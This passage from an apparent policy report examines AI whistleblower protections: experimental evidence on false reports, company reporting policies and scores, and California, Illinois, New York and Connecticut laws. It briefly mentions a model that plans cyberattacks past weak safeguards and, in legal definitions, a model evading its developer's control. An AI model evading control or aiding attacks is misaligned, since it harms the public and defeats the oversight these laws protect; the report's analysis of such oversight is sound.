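|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who made a false report when they could | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees who made a false report when they could | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
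| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection led to more true reports and many more false ones. Prosecutors investigated a smaller share of all reports, so more of the misconduct went undetected, and employers broke the rule at least as often as before.

The false reports explain only part of this. In another version of the game, employees gained protection only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct, which removed the incentive to lie. False reporting by less productive employees fell to 19%, and 76% of reports were true, a higher share than in the version without protection. Yet prosecutors investigated only 79% of reports. They may have underestimated how reliable the reports were. Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend this rule for real laws, because a worker might have to wait years for a court to confirm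 the misconduct.

The effect on employers also depended on the incentives. When replacements were no more productive than the weaker employees, protection did reduce rule-breaking somewhat, but prosecutors again became less willing to investigate.

The game made lying unusually attractive because a false report carried no penalty and guaranteed the employee's job. Real laws usually require whistleblowers to reasonably believe what they report, and still allow employers to dismiss a whistleblower for unrelated reasons, such as poor performance. Field evidence is also more encouraging. Safety complaints increased after unemployment benefits rose, and at least some of the additional complaints were about real hazards.

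The prosecutors' behaviour seems more likely to carry over to AI. Officials who receive more warnings than they can check may start to discount all of them, especially when the claims are hard to verify, as many about AI are. To benefit from additional reports, a government would probably do better to hire technical staff to assess them than to penalise unfounded ones, because penalties could also frighten honest workers.

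### Secrecy inside companies

If all employees can safely go to the government, a company might tell its employees less. It could restrict worrying test results to a handful of people, which would leave fewer colleagues to spot a mistake and make any whistleblower easier to identify.

There seems to be no direct evidence that companies do this. In the most relevant laboratory experiment, a manager could embezzle money from a third party, an employee could report it, and the manager then decided whether to cooperate with the employee. The results suggested that protection could deter embezzlement but could also reduce cooperation if it made it harder for employees to show they were trustworthy. The experiment measured cooperation between two people, so it is weak evidence of how much information a company would share with thousands of people.

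AI companies already restrict access to sensitive work to guard against theft and leaks. Restricting it further would hurt the companies themselves, because engineers cannot fix a weakness they do not know about. For those reasons, a law that covers everyone who works on the models would probably add only modestly to secrecy. A law that covers only certain jobs could distort companies' behaviour more, since a company could give sensitive tests to uncovered workers, such as contractors.

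### Public reports that spread a danger

Suppose a tester discovers how to make a model plan attacks on a power grid. Attackers could learn from a newspaper article about the discovery which model to use and roughly how to get round its safeguards. Even if the article left out the method, rival developers and hostile governments would learn that the capability was possible.

A confidential report to an official avoids most of this danger if the office keeps it secure. But an office that collects detailed accounts of what the most dangerous models can do would be an attractive target for spies. LawAI recommends choosing an agency with experience handling sensitive information about AI security.

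Confidentiality can also do harm if officials ignore the warning. Once a company has released the model, attackers may find the same weakness while power grid operators do not know they need better defences. Legislators could therefore protect workers who publicly reveal that a danger exists after officials have failed to act, but not workers who publish instructions for exploiting it. Some cases would be hard to classify, but a grid operator can usually prepare for an attack without knowing exactly how to make the model plan one.

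### False assurance

A worker who trusts a narrow law may speak up and then find that it does not cover her job, the kind of danger she reported or the person she told. Without the law, she might have stayed quiet or asked a lawyer first, so the law can leave her worse off. This is the most damaging objection to the no-regret claim, because the law itself causes the harm by leading her to believe she is protected.

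Critics say SB 53, which protects only employees with certain safety responsibilities, is unclear. The San Francisco Public Press asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, whether the law protects people who report a danger before it causes harm. "I think it would be before or after," he said. The outlet argued instead that most reports qualify only after someone has been hurt. Wiener's answer seems closer to the law, which protects reports of a catastrophic risk, but he sounded unsure, and few engineers could settle the question confidently themselves.

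The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act could create similar misunderstandings. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that gaps in the bill could leave out evaluators hired to test the most advanced models, even though they are among the people best placed to notice a danger.

A narrow law can harm workers who wrongly believe it protects them. Suppose ten employees each learn of a danger, and none would report it under existing law. A new law covers three of them, but news reports call it protection for AI whistleblowers. Five speak up, and their employers fire the two it doesn't cover. If the dangers are severe, the five warnings may be worth far more than two careers. If the dangers are minor, the warnings may be worth less than what the two workers lost. The law would then fail the no-regret test in the scenario where AI risk is small.

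After the two dismissals, colleagues who saw what happened might also stop trusting whistleblower laws, including ones that do cover them.

Nobody seems to have measured how often workers speak out because they wrongly believe the law protects them, but the early Sarbanes-Oxley claims that failed on legal grounds suggest that workers misjudge what a law covers. LawAI expects publicity to encourage protected workers, but it will mislead others if headlines overstate whom the law covers.

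### Which designs stay cheap

The European figures suggest that narrowing the subjects an AI law covers would save little on administration, and it would make false assurance more likely. Employers would have spent €1.20 billion a year under a version of the directive limited to fraud and other illegal activity affecting the EU's finances. The preferred version, which also covered areas such as product safety, public health and the environment, would have cost 11% more. Employers need a reporting channel and some training under either version, and broader coverage mainly adds reports to investigate.

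Limiting who may receive the most sensitive reports has fewer drawbacks than limiting who may make them. A law could cover everyone who works on a company's models, including contractors, and protect confidential reports to any government agency, with matching immunity for trade secrets. Workers would not need to know which agency handles AI, and the information would not reach competitors. A short notice could explain these rules and what the law does not protect, such as giving confidential documents to a journalist.

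Costs rise when a law requires annual training for every employee, protects the publication of any secret about AI, or makes it impossible to dismiss anyone who has filed a report. A duty to investigate every report can also be expensive. If legislators provide no money for it, the budget estimate may look small, but officials will have to leave some warnings unread or make workers wait years for an answer.

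## What can a company do without a law?

A company can adopt most of the cheaper protections without waiting for legislation, and some take little more than a letter. Managers can tell staff in writing that they may take concerns to a regulator without asking permission. They can also release former employees from old non-disparagement agreements, as OpenAI did for most of its former employees in 2024. A release is harder to reverse than most voluntary steps. In California, a written release ends an obligation even if the company gets nothing in return, so a later chief executive could not revive it.

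Other measures need people to run them, such as an anonymous reporting channel. The channel works best if investigators can ask the sender questions without learning who they are, because a first report of a technical problem rarely contains enough information to act on. Reports should also reach the board, since the executives who approved a release are poorly placed to judge a complaint about it. A company can also extend its no-retaliation promise to contractors, set deadlines for replying to reports, and publish how many it receives and what it did about them.

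### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI published a three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a thirteen-page one in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) promises not to retaliate against employees, contractors or anyone else providing services to it for raising a concern in good faith, which it defines as having a reasonable belief. It also allows them to go to any outside authority, such as a regulator, the police or Congress, without telling the company first.

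OpenAI handles misconduct and safety concerns differently. Misconduct means a breach of the law or company policy, or a workplace hazard. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a rule. The company normally updates the worker within 30 days. In some cases, including retaliation complaints, it may ask the worker about retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

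An AI safety concern can be about any risk of harm from OpenAI's technology, even if no one broke a rule. The compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may refer the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for finishing it.

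If the employee in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical reported a model that can plan cyberattacks, OpenAI would probably investigate the misdescribed test results but only review the weak safeguards. OpenAI has a reason to treat them differently, because colleagues can disagree in good faith about a risk and there may be no violation to find. But a deadline for responding would only require the company to answer the employee, which it could do without agreeing.

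OpenAI's policy covers former employees only in an appendix for the European Union, even though the 2024 dispute was about them. Outside the EU, the policy also does not protect workers who go to the press, and OpenAI lists media leaks as an example of misconduct.

### The campaign for publication

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, began a campaign in July 2025 to persuade the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 signatories joined, including academics, legal experts and former AI company employees. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels of transparency. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that a policy exists. At Level 1, it publishes the policy in enough detail for outsiders to judge. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports,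 their outcomes and the share of whistleblowers who later left the company. AIWI rates no AI company at Level 2.

AIWI argues that publishing whistleblowing policies does not harm a company competitively, because they contain no trade secrets. Publication also helps nervous employees, who can read the policies on a public website without anyone having to know. One employee told AIWI that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly", and a former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in whistleblower training.

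When the campaign began, only OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages dangerous capabilities. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that staff could report anonymously through an outside vendor's software. The reports went to an executive, either the company's Responsible Scaling Officer or, if they concerned that officer, its president. Anthropic says an unpublished internal policy covers violations of law more broadly. It updated the public policy in February 2026, adding reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

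AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first company to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. That may be too generous, because California's SB 53, which requires an anonymous internal channel, took effect two weeks after Anthropic published.

The table below compares six companies. The scores come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. xAI's entry on coverage comes from its answer to an earlier Future of Life Institute survey (2025).

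| Company | What the public can read | Who is covered | Anonymous channel | Deadlines for replies | Policy score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Employees, contractors and others providing services | Yes, with two-way messages | 2 business days and 30 days, for misconduct only | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework; the broader policy is private | Employees and board members, apparently also research partners | Yes, with two-way messages | None published | 5.7 |
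| Google DeepMind | No policy; Google's code of conduct is public | Employees and extended workforce | No two-way channel disclosed | None published | 5.6 |
| Meta | No full policy; a code of conduct summarises it | Broad, by Meta's account | Hotline; a channel for AI risks is in development | None published | 4.7 |
| Microsoft | Annual whistleblowing statistics | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not graded |
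| xAI | No policy | Employees only | None published | None published | 1.0 |

The index mentions Microsoft only as an example of a large company that publishes whistleblowing statistics every year. These statistics show whether people use a channel, but not whether managers act on the reports. Microsoft allegedly failed to act in the Copilot Designer case. Of the other five companies, Anthropic has come closest to publishing such figures, by informally giving METR, the outside evaluator, some information about how much its staff use the system.

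### What the AI Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, using evidence it collected until 3 June 2026. It took most of the items from an international standard on whistleblowing systems, guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU's Whistleblowing Directive. It added some specific to AI, such as protection for reporting that a company had deceived outside evaluators. The overall score is the average of the scores for the five areas into which the items are grouped. A company gets zero on any item for which the institute found no information.

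The leading companies scored highest for offering several ways to report and forbidding retaliation, and lowest for checking whether their reporting systems work. None earned points for measuring the systems' effectiveness, having them audited by an outside party, or monitoring for retaliation for a year after an investigation. Only Meta earned points for training.

The differences between the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes it. Full marks on this item would raise OpenAI's average from 5.4 to about 5.6. But the institute also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, while AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that the policy does not explicitly commit to one. Google's 5.6 depends heavily on its own survey answers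 about a policy that outsiders cannot read. xAI's score is much lower, but the institute had little information about xAI's system, which may be better than the score suggests.

OpenAI also scored zero for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators. That score is harsh, because the company's policy does protect reports to regulators. But the policy names only public authorities. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI fired him three months later over how he had communicated with METR, which is not a public body. The policy would have given him little help, whichever side is right about the facts.

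The institute judged companies' conduct separately. To meet its standard, a company should have no credible retaliation case in the past 24 months and a staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The survey is probably the better test, since a company can also avoid retaliation cases by making staff too afraid to speak up.

Seven outside experts then graded each company's governance on its structure, whistleblowing policy and record. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but its record lowered its grade. It had obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta relied on a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she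 left. In July 2024, Anthropic had publicly renounced such clauses in severance agreements.

### Promises that governments have asked for

Some governments have encouraged companies to make these promises. In January 2025 the New Jersey Assembly passed a resolution urging generative AI companies to set up anonymous channels, stop retaliating, give up non-disparagement agreements and protect outside researchers who identify risks. Cortese and colleagues note that the resolution is non-binding, and that a matching one was still pending in the state Senate in August 2025. Companies can ignore the resolution as easily as they could ignore the similar requests that the "Right to Warn" signatories made seven months earlier.

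The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI puts more pressure on companies. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. According to a summary by METR, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance another way. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's obligations for general-purpose AI in August 2026.

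Signatories to the Code commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples include not retaliating against employees who give the authorities information about systemic risks, and telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy. Because these are only examples, a company might argue that it can promote one by other means. The Code also suggests putting the policy on the company's website, which xAI, a signatory, has not done.

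### When a promise binds an employer

A California employee dismissed for reporting a danger that breaks no law may have no statute to rely on, and may have to argue that the employer broke its own policy. Courts in many US states allow this in principle. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Duldulao v. Saint Mary of Nazareth Hospital* (1987) that a handbook becomes a contract if it contains a promise clear enough for an employee to take as an offer, the employer has distributed it so that the employee knows what it contains, and the employee starts or continues work after learning of it. OpenAI's statement that workers "are protected from Retaliation" for going to an outside authority might be clear enough, but its statement that it will "aim to acknowledge" a report within two days probably is not.

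Employers usually defeat such claims with a disclaimer. They state in the handbook that it is not a contract, or have new employees sign an agreement that their employment is at will. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that a handbook disclaimer does not settle every case, but observed that courts had mostly refused to let an implied promise override an at-will agreement that the employee had signed. AIWI reports that at-will disclaimers are standard at US technology companies. It found no language in OpenAI's policy that would make the promise enforceable beyond what statutes already require, and no warning to employees that the promise might be voluntary.

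Even without a disclaimer, management can often withdraw the promise. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and leaves vested benefits alone. An AI company in San Francisco could therefore probably announce that from next quarter it will no longer protect reports of dangers that break no law, and its employees would have little recourse. The Illinois Supreme Court was stricter in *Doyle v. Holy Cross Hospital* (1999), holding that an employer could not reduce existing employees' handbook rights without giving them something in return.

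AI companies have already retreated from other safety promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally when their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement. A whistleblower policy would cost far less to keep than those pledges, so companies may find it easier to stand by. But they would be most tempted to abandon it when an employee is about to reveal something that could cost them a lot of money.

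A company that wants employees to trust its promise can give up some of this freedom. It can state that the policy creates enforceable rights (one of AIWI's criteria for Level 1) and repeat the promise in each employment contract. It can agree that no later change will affect anyone who has already made a report. The contract could also specify a remedy, for example that an employee's shares continue to vest if a court or arbitrator finds retaliation.

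### What companies can do better than legislators

Companies can act much faster than legislators. OpenAI withdrew its exit terms the same month Vox exposed them, while SB 53 took effect nineteen months later.

Companies can also protect reports that no statute covers. OpenAI's examples of AI safety concerns include new risks from a model's capabilities and weak safeguards against misuse, and neither necessarily involves breaking the law.

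A company can also protect people who do not work for it. Gitau and colleagues explain that researchers at outside evaluation organisations often test a model under a partnership between their employer and the developer. They are neither the developer's employees nor its contractors. The developer could still protect them by promising, in its agreement with their employer, not to cut off access because a researcher made a report in good faith.

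Internal reports can also solve a problem sooner. An engineer who finds a weak safeguard before a release may only need to tell a colleague who has the authority to delay it, and no confidential information has to leave the company. Most whistleblowers seem to prefer this route. AIWI cites SEC figures from 2021 showing that three-quarters of award recipients had first raised the matter inside their company.

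AIWI also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. This figure does not show how often internal reports lead to retaliation. It would be high even if retaliation were rare, because most people report internally first and an employer can hardly retaliate over a confidential tip it never learns about.

A worker who reports a concern only through the company's channel has no protection under Dodd-Frank, and company lawyers who receive a complaint must act in the company's interest. AIWI therefore advises workers to consult their own lawyer before raising a serious concern internally, even at a company with a good policy. One employee told AIWI that using official channels would probably lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A worker would struggle to prove such consequences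 under any policy.

### Why a company may not want to go first

A company that makes strong promises takes risks that its competitors avoid. Suppose it announces that its staff filed 60 safety reports last year, while its rivals publish nothing. Journalists and litigants will ask about the 60, even if the rivals received more reports about worse problems. If the company also makes its policy enforceable, only its own employees can sue on it. It may recruit more easily, since researchers who worry about safety have reason to prefer an employer that will listen to them, but they cannot easily compare employers while most policies are private.

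If the law required every developer to publish its figures, much of this disadvantage would disappear. Sixty reports would then be unremarkable, and a company that reported none might have to explain why. A minimum standard would also stop a competitor from saving money by closing its reporting channel or threatening its critics.

California's SB 53 already seems to have influenced what companies promise. OpenAI's revised policy is dated eleven days after the law took effect and mentions reports that the company has broken it. According to AIWI, OpenAI said it was already working on a revision when AIWI sent its recommendations. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a channel for reports of any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which is close to the statute's wording. Some of the recent progress on voluntary policies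 may therefore be preparation for legal duties.

State law can also make a company's own promises enforceable. METR explains that under SB 53 a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework. An employee in California who reports such a breach has legal protection because the breach violates the law. A company could make its whistleblower promises harder to ignore by including them in the framework, though a fine would not compensate a worker who had lost their job. The risk of a fine also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

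A legal minimum also does little for workers who don't know about it. AIWI judged that OpenAI's policy met SB 53's main structural requirements, but found no mention of the monthly progress updates the law requires during an investigation or the annual notice of employees' rights.

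## How have US states tied AI whistleblower rules to existing labour law?

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which turned some of the promises in company whistleblowing policies into legal duties. New York, Connecticut and Illinois have since passed their own laws on the most advanced AI models. All four states already had a general whistleblower statute, so legislators had to decide what an AI law should add.

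California and Illinois created separate protections for AI safety staff and kept their general whistleblower statutes in force. New York's legislators dropped the protections they had proposed, so workers there rely on the state's general statute. Connecticut's legislators wrote a short section that refers to the state's general statute and adds little to it.

The laws apply to frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Extra duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

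| | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 | New York, RAISE Act | Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 |
| Who may report a breach of the AI law | All employees | All employees | Everyone whom Labor Law 740 protects, including individual contractors | Few duties to breach |
| Who may report a danger that breaks no law | Covered employees, if the risk is catastrophic | All employees, under the general Act | Everyone whom Labor Law 740 protects | Covered employees, if the risk is catastrophic |
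| Anonymous internal channel | Large developers | Large developers | Not required | Large developers, from January 2027 |
| Updates to the worker | Monthly | Monthly | Not required | "Reasonable" |
| Penalty for retaliation | Up to $10,000, plus damages | As in the general Act | As in Labor Law 740 | Up to $1,000, paid to the state |
| The employee in the cyberattack example | Probably protected, for reporting the false test results | Probably protected | Probably protected | Doubtful |

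### California's two tiers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the whole act, which adds a whistleblower chapter to the state's Labor Code. The act's disclosure rules require large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

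Together these parts create two tiers of protection. A company that breaks one of the disclosure duties violates state law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the violation. For example, a recruiter who reports that the company hid an incident from the state has the same protection as a safety researcher.

The second tier concerns dangerous activities that break no law, and it protects only covered employees, whom the Labor Code defines as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. It also forbids contracts that prevent such a report. A safety engineer in San Francisco who wants to warn the government about a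 lawful release that poses a catastrophic risk is much better protected than before 2026, but a recruiter who sent the same warning would have no protection under either tier.

It is not yet clear exactly who counts as a covered employee under SB 53. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), sets out two readings. A broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because the Labor Code's definition of an incident includes a theft of model weights that causes a loss of property. A narrow reading would include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most people whose work relates to AI safety, but expects a court may have to decide. Genuine contractors fall outside both tiers, although companies often hire them to look for weaknesses in models.

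A covered employee may report a danger that breaks no law to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. This list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. An employee who sent a warning there could lose protection, unless the warning also revealed a violation of law.

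Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also asks whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority under SB 53, and whether the law means the state or the US Attorney General. It seems to mean the state Attorney General, because it requires the Attorney General to report every year to the California Legislature on what covered employees have disclosed.

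### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of these ways:

1. It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
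2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and information that people could already find elsewhere. A fall in the company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

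A risk of killing exactly 50 people would not meet the threshold. LawAI calls this threshold unprecedented and notes that New York protects warnings about significant harm to even one person. It adds that a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate incidents without meeting the threshold, because no single incident would be large enough.

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. Luskin writes that whistleblowers would have to show that the risk is foreseeable and material. Both overstate the burden, since the law requires only reasonable cause to believe in the danger. But a researcher who finds that a model gives good advice on making a poison still has to estimate how many victims there could be before she knows whether she can safely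 report it.

The employee in the cyberattack example would struggle to meet this test. The company's evaluators expected tens of millions of dollars in damage, so the employee would need good grounds to believe that crippled infrastructure would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. According to LawAI, an attack that a human directs does not count, however large. That may rule out this example, because the model needed a little prompting.

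The employee has a better claim over the misdescribed test results. A large developer violates SB 53 if it makes a materially false statement about how it followed its own framework, even if the risk falls below the threshold. If the employee reasonably believed the company had made such a statement, section 1102.5 would protect a report to any government agency.

### Reporting inside the company and going to court

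A large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 anonymously within the company. It must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

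LawAI found that employees may use this channel if they believe in good faith that something is wrong, but are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still lose their job if the company identified them. The law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify who made a report, which is easier when fewer people can use the channel.

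The burden of proof in an employee's lawsuit is the same as under section 1102.5. Once the employee shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action without the report. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees.

A covered employee can also ask for an early court order against the retaliation. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An order stays in force while the company appeals. An early order could matter more than the size of any eventual award, since a case such as Trevor Murray's against UBS can last more than a decade.

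SB 53 left California's penalty for retaliation at $10,000. A large developer that fires an employee who reported an incident can be liable for that amount plus any damages, compared with up to $1 million for hiding the incident from the state. LawAI expects employees to be entitled to damages. Luskin is less confident because the new chapter does not mention back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and she predicts litigation over what workers can recover.

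### What California leaves in place

A savings clause states that a new law leaves workers' other rights intact. This blocks an employer's argument that a narrow new law has replaced a broader, older one that overlaps with it. Without the clause, an AI company could claim, for example, that legislators gave rights to safety staff in 2025 because they wanted other AI workers to have none.

SB 53 has several clauses that preserve existing rights. In FindLaw's text of the act, section 1107.1 "does not impair or limit the applicability of Section 1102.5", and it specifically preserves "the rights of employees who are not covered employees" to report violations of SB 53. Its remedies are "cumulative", meaning that they add to those in other state laws, so a covered employee can sue under both sections. Under a separate clause, the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing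 law".

Luskin doubts whether this wording covers the court-made claim for dismissal that violates public policy. The separate clause probably does, since such a claim is a remedy under existing law. It is harder to predict whether a worker outside the safety staff could win this claim after warning about a danger that breaks no law. The worker could argue that SB 53 makes preventing catastrophes a clear public policy of the state. The company would reply that legislators chose to protect only covered employees.

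SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a secrecy term in a military contract might override the law's whistleblower protections. Luskin objects to the related exclusion of lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk, citing nuclear tests in Nevada, which were lawful but harmed people's health.

### Illinois amends its general law

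Illinois legislators backed SB 315 by 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July (McDonald Hopkins, *Big tech, meet big oversight*, 2026). The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies much of California's whistleblower chapter, including the casualty threshold, the anonymous channel and the monthly and quarterly updates. It adds the state's emergency management agency, which handles AI incidents, to the permitted recipients of reports, so employees who report a danger there are protected even if the danger breaks no law.

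The copied rules have a different effect in Illinois because the state's general Whistleblower Act is broader. It already lets any employee report a substantial and specific danger, with no minimum number of victims, so the new rule on catastrophic risk gives safety staff almost no new right to speak.

Without a savings clause, the section might have weakened existing protections, because a company could have argued that the new threshold of more than 50 people replaced the lower one for AI workers. Legislators prevented this by stating that the section "does not impair or limit the applicability of the Whistleblower Act".

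SB 315 improves on the general Act's rules about gag policies, which cover only reports of violations. From January 2027, a frontier developer also may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making any report the Act protects, including a warning about a danger that breaks no law.

Enforcement still depends largely on the general Whistleblower Act. SB 315 sets no rules of its own on burden of proof, legal fees or court orders, and it expressly creates no private right to sue over violations. Its civil penalties of up to $3 million do not apply to retaliation. A dismissed safety researcher would therefore probably have to sue under the Whistleblower Act, which legislators amended to cover anyone who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith.

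That amendment does not specify who must receive a report for it to be protected, while the neighbouring provisions cover reports to government bodies, supervisors and certain company leaders. A worker who told a journalist or an outside evaluator that a company had broken SB 315 could therefore argue that the amendment protects them. The company would answer that legislators are unlikely to have extended protection to press reports in a single sentence. No court can have considered the question yet, since the law is not in force.

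SB 315's secrecy rules also seem to contain a drafting mistake. They exempt employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but Section 30 is a savings clause, and employees report under Section 20. Another exemption might cover their reports, and legislators could easily correct the number.

The general Act probably already protected the employee in the cyberattack example, because it covers the danger itself. From January, the false account of the tests could also violate SB 315, which would give the employee a second ground for protection.

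### New York relies on the law it had

Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, listed four things AI companies needed to do, including not firing employees who flag risks. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the bill originally protected both employees and contractors. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* adds that workers could have asked for court orders against their employers and would have kept their rights under other laws and contracts.

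Legislators later removed these protections. Bores said they did so because New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all) of the conduct" in the whistleblower section.

An amendment removed the act's employee protections before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a rewrite that brought it closer to SB 53, following lobbying by OpenAI and others. Her stated objection was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That objection concerned the bill in general and does not explain why the whistleblower section was removed.

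Bores was largely right about New York's Labor Law. Section 740 protects more people than California's second tier, including former employees and individual contractors, and it covers substantial and specific dangers of any size. A New York worker who warns about a risk to ten people is therefore better protected than a San Francisco safety researcher with the same evidence.

But New York's section 740 does not require an anonymous channel, progress updates or quarterly reports to directors. It also usually expects workers to try to notify a supervisor before going to a public body, which California and Illinois do not. New York therefore gives workers a broader right to report concerns, but California does more to make companies consider them.

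The RAISE Act still creates new violations for workers to report. Under the final text from the New York State Senate, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking either rule violates state law, so section 740 protects a worker who reports it. The act also says, in the same words as California's, that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

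Section 740 would still protect the employee in the cyberattack example for warning about a serious danger. From January 2027, the misdescribed tests would probably strengthen the employee's case, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services would be an obvious place to send the report.

### Connecticut's short section

Connecticut's governor signed a law on AI and online safety on 27 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). One section covers whistleblowers at frontier developers. It uses California's casualty threshold and a similar definition of a covered employee, but leaves out the danger that a model will evade its developer's control, as Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) points out. The section might not apply to a researcher who found signs of such evasion until the model attempted a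 cyberattack or a serious crime.

A section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) forbids a company to have a rule, policy or contract that allows retaliation. Few companies would put such a rule in writing, and read literally, the section might not apply to a manager who fired someone in retaliation. Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* nevertheless summarises it as a ban on retaliation itself.

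Connecticut's drafters also seem to have rearranged California's wording by mistake. SB 53 includes managers and certain colleagues among the people who may receive a report. Connecticut's section instead bars companies from authorising those people to retaliate, and it does not list who may receive a report. A court might interpret the section generously, but a worker could not count on that.

Only the Attorney General can bring a case under the section, seeking a court order or a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, paid to the state. The section preserves other remedies and forbids policies that punish employees for using section 31-51m, the state's general whistleblower statute. But that statute covers reports of lawbreaking, and Kilpatrick notes that Connecticut, unlike California, requires no safety plans or transparency reports. The employee in the cyberattack example could not use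 the new law to report the false test results, and the danger would probably fall below the law's threshold.

### Did the late amendments make California's protections an illusion?

The San Francisco Public Press argues that SB 53 appears to protect whistleblowers while excluding most of them. Early drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The California Legislature's analysis of one draft also describes protections for contractors who report risks. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, legislators replaced dozens of lines and limited the new chapter to employees whose job responsibilities include critical safety incidents.

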